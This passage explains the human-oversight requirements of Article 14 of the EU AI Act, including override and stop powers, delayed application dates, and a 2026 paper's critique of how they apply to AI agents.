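- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
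- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU has delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants. The later one covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk. Article 14 would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that only edits a company's website.

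Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Article 14 requires effective oversight, not just a person's presence, so a log of approvals that nobody read should not be enough to comply. It sets no general limit on how many agents one person may supervise. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.
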